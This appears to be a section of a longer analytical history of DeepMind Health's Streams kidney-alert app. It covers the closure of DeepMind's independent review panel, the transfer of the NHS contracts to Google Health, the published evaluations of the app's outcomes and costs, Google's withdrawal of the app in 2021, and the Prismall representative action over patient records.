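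DeepMind was right about the records. Google had not taken over any contract by 13 November, so Booth's "data included" was premature. The trusts' instructions would still bind Google if it took over the contracts, so it could not lawfully use a patient's blood test from Streams to choose which advertisements to show them.

Suleyman had written that DeepMind "operates autonomously from Google", and had promised that patient data would not be associated with Google's products. Moving Streams to Google would break that promise as he had worded it. Streams would become a Google product, so every record in it would be associated with one, however well Google protected the data.

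The trusts' consent did not solve this. A trust could release DeepMind from a contract, but Suleyman had made his promise to the public, and patients had no say. Refusing would also have been awkward for a trust. Sam Smith of medConfidential thought that hospitals could use break clauses in their contracts, but that this would cause the NHS and DeepMind some embarrassment. And a hospital could not easily keep both Streams and DeepMind, because the people who built and maintained the app were moving to Google.

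Powles told the *Financial Times* that she had always considered the promise "meaningless without a contractual back-up". Huppert had made a similar point in June, when he asked for binding commitments that would survive Suleyman's departure. Suleyman had not left, and was one of the three people who signed the announcement.

### The end of the panel

The *Financial Times* learned on the day of the announcement that DeepMind would also close the panel. A spokesperson said the panel "was a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future" because the unit would now be part of a global effort. Research Professional News also attributed the closure to the move.

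This explanation is partly convincing, because a panel that DeepMind created for a unit of about 100 people would have had no obvious authority over a division run from California. But the Streams team was staying in London, and every hospital with a contract for the app was in England. The panel had written in June that its principles were "not UK exclusive" and "should apply across the world". DeepMind had agreed then to let the panel judge it against those principles every year, but it ended the arrangement before the first year was up, when the three new reviewers had barely started.

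On 15 April 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that disagreements about the panel's effectiveness had "dogged" one of the technology industry's best-known attempts to govern itself. The technology news site Slashdot quoted this passage from the article's opening in *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*.

The panel's second report shows where such disagreements could have arisen. DeepMind claimed in its self-assessment that the reviewers had "unrestricted access" to its work, while Huppert used the more cautious word "broad" in his foreword. The panel had discussed the business model with DeepMind in detail but still could not tell the public what it was. DeepMind had the final say on new panel members and did not have to follow the panel's recommendations.

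The panel planned to finish with a report on the lessons it had learned, but no published copy has come to light, so the *Journal*'s article is the main public account of the disagreements. Waixel reported in *Royal Free and Google DeepMind* that Huppert spoke about the panel's work at a 2019 data protection conference in Cambridge, where a Linklaters lawyer discussed the audit.

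## What later evidence shows about the warnings, 2019 to 2026

When the panel asked in June 2018 whether Alphabet could overrule DeepMind's promises, DeepMind's founders had been negotiating with Google over control of the company for more than a year. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind whose publisher advertises "unprecedented access", reports that the founders proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If such a board decided by simple majority, Alphabet would have needed the votes of at least two independents to overrule DeepMind.

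In early 2017, before the panel had published its first report, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, proposed folding DeepMind's applied team, which included health, into Google. DeepMind did not announce that the Streams team would move until more than a year and a half later. A term sheet, an outline of a deal that usually comes before a binding contract, followed in early 2018. It fell through that April, two months before the panel published its second report. The talks continued until 2021 and ended without DeepMind's founders getting the independence they had sought.

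The panel had therefore asked about a real possibility. What DeepMind told it about the talks is unknown. The panel wrote of "detailed conversations" about the business model and said some questions were not yet settled, but its discussion of Alphabet mentions neither a proposed board nor Pichai's plan. Critics had been asking much the same thing since 2016, so the panel could have written its question without inside knowledge, even though the question sounds well informed.

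If DeepMind kept the talks from the panel, its claim to have given the reviewers "unrestricted access" was wrong on the subject that mattered most to their business chapter. If the reviewers knew about the talks, they presented as hypothetical something Google's chief executive had already proposed. DeepMind had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the talks secret, since publicity could have damaged them, but patients and hospitals were relying on its promises in the meantime.

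The founders' board would have met only part of the panel's request. The panel wanted DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both DeepMind and Alphabet, but the board would have governed DeepMind as a whole. If Google had absorbed the applied team first, a board overseeing the rest of DeepMind would have had no say over Streams.

### Whether the panel was unfair to Google

Mallaby argues that the panel's reviewers had an incentive to prove their independence by attacking the technology industry, and that Pichai had good reason to close the panel down. He also reports that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who was then president of Alphabet, complained to Mustafa Suleyman about the panel.

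The incentive is plausible. DeepMind had chosen the reviewers, and critics had accused them of going easy on it in 2017, so a harsher second report would have helped their reputations. Some of the business chapter fits this explanation. The chapter opens with the public's complaints about technology giants, including their taxes and their failure to remove harmful content, which had little to do with DeepMind Health's kidney app. It also repeats the saying that if a product is free, "you're the product", although the panel had found no sign that DeepMind Health planned to sell patients' data.

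But the rest of the report makes it unlikely that the reviewers wanted to attack the industry. They said that DeepMind Health was setting a high standard in making Streams easy to use, compared with "the vast majority of providers" of health technology. They called its introduction of the app "robust and user-centred", and suggested that its inexperience had helped it take on problems that others would have dismissed as too difficult. They also wrote that DeepMind had "a very good story to tell" about its work with patients, and advised it to launch its new website earlier than planned in 2019.

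Powles and Hodson had predicted the opposite bias, that reviewers chosen by DeepMind would avoid disagreeing with it on fundamentals. The second report does not fit that theory well either, because who controlled DeepMind's promises was a fundamental question. The panel was generous about DeepMind's conduct and, without contradiction, sceptical about its owner's power.

Mallaby's criticism would be stronger if the panel had accused Google of misusing records. The panel had asked what Alphabet could make DeepMind Health do in future, which could not be judged from good conduct in 2018. Pichai's proposal of early 2017 is better evidence, and it supports the panel. Brin's complaint also supports it, though less strongly, because it shows that one of the most powerful people at Alphabet was taking his objections about the panel directly to its creator.

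Whether Pichai had good reason to close the panel depends on whether one considers Google's interests or patients'. Google was about to take over a health unit along with a group of outsiders whom it would have to fund and who could question it in public, and few chief executives would welcome that. Patients, however, had more use for the panel than before. In the ten months between the announcement of the move and the transfer of the contracts, no comparable body was reporting to the public on which of DeepMind's promises Google would keep.

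### The contracts move to Google

On 18 September 2019, DeepMind (2019) announced that its health team had joined Google Health. Dominic King wrote that the hospitals had been free to choose whether to continue and remained in full control of patient data. Five of the six NHS trusts agreed to transfer their contracts, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019).

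| Trust | Work with DeepMind | What happened in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Free London | Streams | Transferred its agreement and planned to move Streams to Google's cloud |
| Imperial College Healthcare | Streams | Transferred its agreement and continued to use the app |
| Taunton and Somerset | Streams | Transferred its agreement, although it had stopped using the app after a pilot in 2018 |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | Research on eye scans | Transferred its agreement |
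| University College London Hospitals | Research on planning radiotherapy | Transferred its agreement and kept control of the anonymised data |
| Yeovil District Hospital | Streams | Declined and ended its contract |

In November 2018, DeepMind said that it would keep its medical research, but by September 2019 its research partnerships with Moorfields and University College London Hospitals had also moved to Google. Both hospitals had to agree to the move, so it did not breach their contracts. But it shows, as the panel argued, how quickly a company's stated plans can change when nothing binds it to them.

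In its response to Dame Fiona Caldicott's 2017 letter, Royal Free London assured the public that patient data "has never been shared with any Google services, products or ads". Two years later it planned to run Streams on Google Cloud Platform, which it said would improve resilience and let it extend the app to Barnet Hospital. The trust remained the data controller, and storing records in a secure cloud is not misuse. But the plan settled the old ambiguity about Google services, because nobody could still say that the records would "never be connected" to one, at least in the ordinary sense of those words.

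Yeovil's departure is the clearest evidence against lock-in. DeepMind's *Bringing Streams to Yeovil District Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) announced a five-year partnership, but the hospital left after less than two years, saying Streams was "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". This was hardly a protest against Google, since the hospital did not mention privacy and remained an "anchor partner" of Google Health.

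It was also an easy test, because neither hospital had come to depend on Streams. Yeovil had still been working out with DeepMind whether the app would be useful, and Taunton had only run a pilot. The Royal Free had used Streams with patients since early 2017 and would have been a much harder test.

### What Streams achieved at the Royal Free

The panel had declined to judge whether Streams worked until it saw a rigorous evaluation. Two papers appeared in July 2019, eight months after DeepMind said it would close the panel. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) studied people who already had a kidney injury when they arrived at the emergency department. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) studied people who developed one in hospital, and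 also examined costs. Suleyman and King co-authored both papers, but the second paper's analyses were reviewed by a monitoring committee that included a patient and that the paper describes as independent.

Streams sent alerts to a specialist team, which decided in the app whom to see and then followed a set treatment protocol. An earlier randomised trial had found that automated text alerts alone did not improve care, and the Royal Free hoped that adding an organised response would. Because the researchers evaluated the app and the response together, they could not tell how much of any benefit came from DeepMind's software.

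The researchers compared patients' outcomes at the Royal Free Hospital from May 2016 to January 2017, before it introduced Streams, with those from May to September 2017, afterwards. They made the same comparison at Barnet Hospital, which belonged to the same trust but did not have Streams. Care may improve everywhere for reasons unrelated to the app. If recovery rates rise by five percentage points at both hospitals, for example, the app probably did not cause the rise at the Royal Free.

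The main outcome was whether a patient's creatinine, the blood marker the alerts were based on, had returned to no more than 120 per cent of its normal level by the time the patient left hospital. The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no change.

| Measure | Change at the Royal Free | Comparison with Barnet |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery, emergency patients | None detected (odds ratio 1.03) | No significant difference |
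| Kidney recovery, inpatients | None detected (odds ratio 1.00) | No significant difference |
| Kidney injuries that staff failed to recognise, emergency patients | Fell from 12.4 to 3.3 per cent | Not measured |
| Cardiac arrests across the hospital | Fell by about 45 per cent | No significant difference, as arrests also fell at Barnet |
| Average cost of an inpatient admission | Fell by £2,323 | Fell by £2,123 more than at Barnet |

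Streams seems to have helped staff notice kidney injuries. In the sample of emergency patients' notes, missed cases fell from 33 of 266 to 8 of 242. Specialists typically looked at an alert within 14 minutes for inpatients and 11.5 minutes for emergency patients, though nobody had measured the equivalent delay before Streams. Emergency patients whose medicines were harming their kidneys also got treatment about an hour sooner.

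None of this led to a detectable improvement in recovery. The studies were too small to rule one out. For inpatients, the results were compatible with anything from a 42 per cent fall in the odds of recovery to a 71 per cent rise. Creatinine can take hours or days to rise after the damage begins, so even a fast alert may come too late. An improvement was also hard to show at the Royal Free because its death rate was already better than average. Before Streams was introduced, 14.9 per cent of its inpatients with kidney injuries died within 30 days, compared with 18.1 per cent nationally. Barnet was also running its own programmes for sepsis and for patients whose condition was getting worse, which could have hidden a benefit from Streams.

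The fall in cardiac arrests is limited evidence that patients benefited, because the hospital's count excluded those with a formal order against resuscitation. Staff told the researchers that the new system had prompted earlier conversations about how far to take treatment, including whether to attempt resuscitation. If these conversations led to more such orders, the recorded number of arrests could fall even if patients were no healthier.

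The cost saving received the most attention. Digital Health ran the headline *DeepMind’s Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds*. The £2,000 figure comes from subtracting Barnet's fall in costs of about £200 from the Royal Free's fall of about £2,323, but it leaves out the cost of the technology. Connell and colleagues could not say whether the system saved money overall, and estimated that it would only if the technology cost less than about £1,600 per admission.

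They could not fully explain the saving either. No single component of cost fell significantly. They thought shorter stays were one of the main reasons for the saving, but a separate analysis found that the time from alert to discharge had increased at both hospitals. The two analyses measured length of stay differently, which may explain the conflict, but a hospital would want it resolved before agreeing to pay a supplier a share of the savings.

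DeepMind had hoped to tie its fees to measured improvements, and these results show how difficult that would have been. A contract based on better kidney recovery would have paid DeepMind nothing, and one based on savings would have needed a more precise estimate, because the likely range ran from £222 to £4,024 per admission. At that range, a hospital with 1,000 such admissions a year would have saved between about £0.2 million and £4 million, before paying for the app. The panel was right to ask how DeepMind would make money, because the evidence on Streams did not give DeepMind or the hospitals a reliable basis for setting a price.

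### The withdrawal of Streams

Google confirmed in August 2021 that it would shut Streams down, less than two years after taking over the contracts. By then nearly all the trusts had reportedly stopped using it. Telecare Aware reported in *Another Google termination* that every contract except the Royal Free's had expired. Google told Olsen for *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that the Royal Free would keep using the app "for the near future". The trust's original five-year partnership with DeepMind, signed in November 2016, was also nearly over.

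The news came days after reports that Google was breaking up its health division. David Feinberg, who had run it since it began, was leaving to lead Cerner, a maker of electronic health records. Mukherjee (2021), in *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech’s quixotic health ambitions persist*, quoted Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, as saying that Google was moving some health teams "closer to product areas". Google had set up the division to bring its scattered health projects together, and this move undid that purpose. The division was also the global effort that DeepMind had cited as its reason for ending the panel.

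Business Insider's *Google is pulling the plug on Streams* (2021) presented the app's closure as a consequence of the break-up. Google said it had decided before the reorganisation to drop Streams and concentrate on a single tool for clinicians, Care Studio, which it was testing in American hospitals. Google's explanation may well be true, but the difference would have mattered little to a hospital using Streams, because in both accounts the product ended when Google's priorities changed.

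The panel's warning about monopoly did not come true for Streams. Most hospitals left or let their contracts run out, and then the supplier left. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an app can suffer whether it leaves or the supplier does, because it has to retrain its staff and find a replacement. The Royal Free at least had planned from the start to keep its existing systems.

This does not show that open standards prevented lock-in. Streams did not last long enough or spread widely enough to become the platform DeepMind had planned, so no trust had to replace a large set of other companies' apps that depended on DeepMind's server.

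The withdrawal is better evidence about the business model. Of the possible motives the panel listed in 2018, the choice of Care Studio best fits using experience gained in Britain to earn money abroad, though it does not prove that Google had planned this all along. DeepMind had promised to share its longer-term plans once they were further advanced, but Google dropped the main product first.

### The patients' case against Google

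Andrew Prismall sued Google UK and DeepMind over the original transfer of patient records, claiming misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million people (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). This was a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the "same interest" in a claim. Because the others do not have to sign up, it is one of the few practical ways to bring a case for so many people.

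The "same interest" requirement also weakened the case. According to UIA's *Court of Appeal rejects class action claim for misuse of private information*, Mrs Justice Heather Williams struck out the claim in May 2023, following the Supreme Court's reasoning in the data protection case *Lloyd v Google* (2021). In a claim brought on behalf of a group, the judge has to consider the "lowest common denominator", the group member with the weakest case, and if that person would lose, the claim fails for everyone.

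Prismall sued on behalf of 1.6 million people, so he had to argue from what all of them had in common. The High Court found that they had no realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy on that basis. *Private by default* (2025), an academic article on the secondary use of patient data, notes that the transferred records included details of HIV, drug overdoses and abortions. A patient with an HIV diagnosis could argue strongly that the record was private, but most of the group did not share that diagnosis, so Prismall had to leave the most serious possible harms out of his argument.

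The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 11 December 2024 in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024). The judges concluded that representative actions over private information would always be "very difficult to bring", as quoted in Henderson Chambers' *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (2025). Lawyers can limit a claim to what every member of a group has in common, but the remaining claim may be too weak to win.

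Google and DeepMind won without a trial, so the courts never decided whether they had handled the records properly. The case concerned the transfer that began in 2015, so it could not show how Google treated the data after 2019. The best evidence on misuse therefore remains the ICO's ruling against the Royal Free and the later audit, which found that DeepMind was using the records only to provide Streams.

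The ruling strengthens the panel's argument for binding commitments. Hospitals could enforce their contracts with DeepMind, but patients could not be sure that a court would enforce the company's public promises. After *Prismall*, a patient who believes a company has misused their medical record can still complain to the ICO or try to sue alone, but 1.6 million patients have little chance of suing together.
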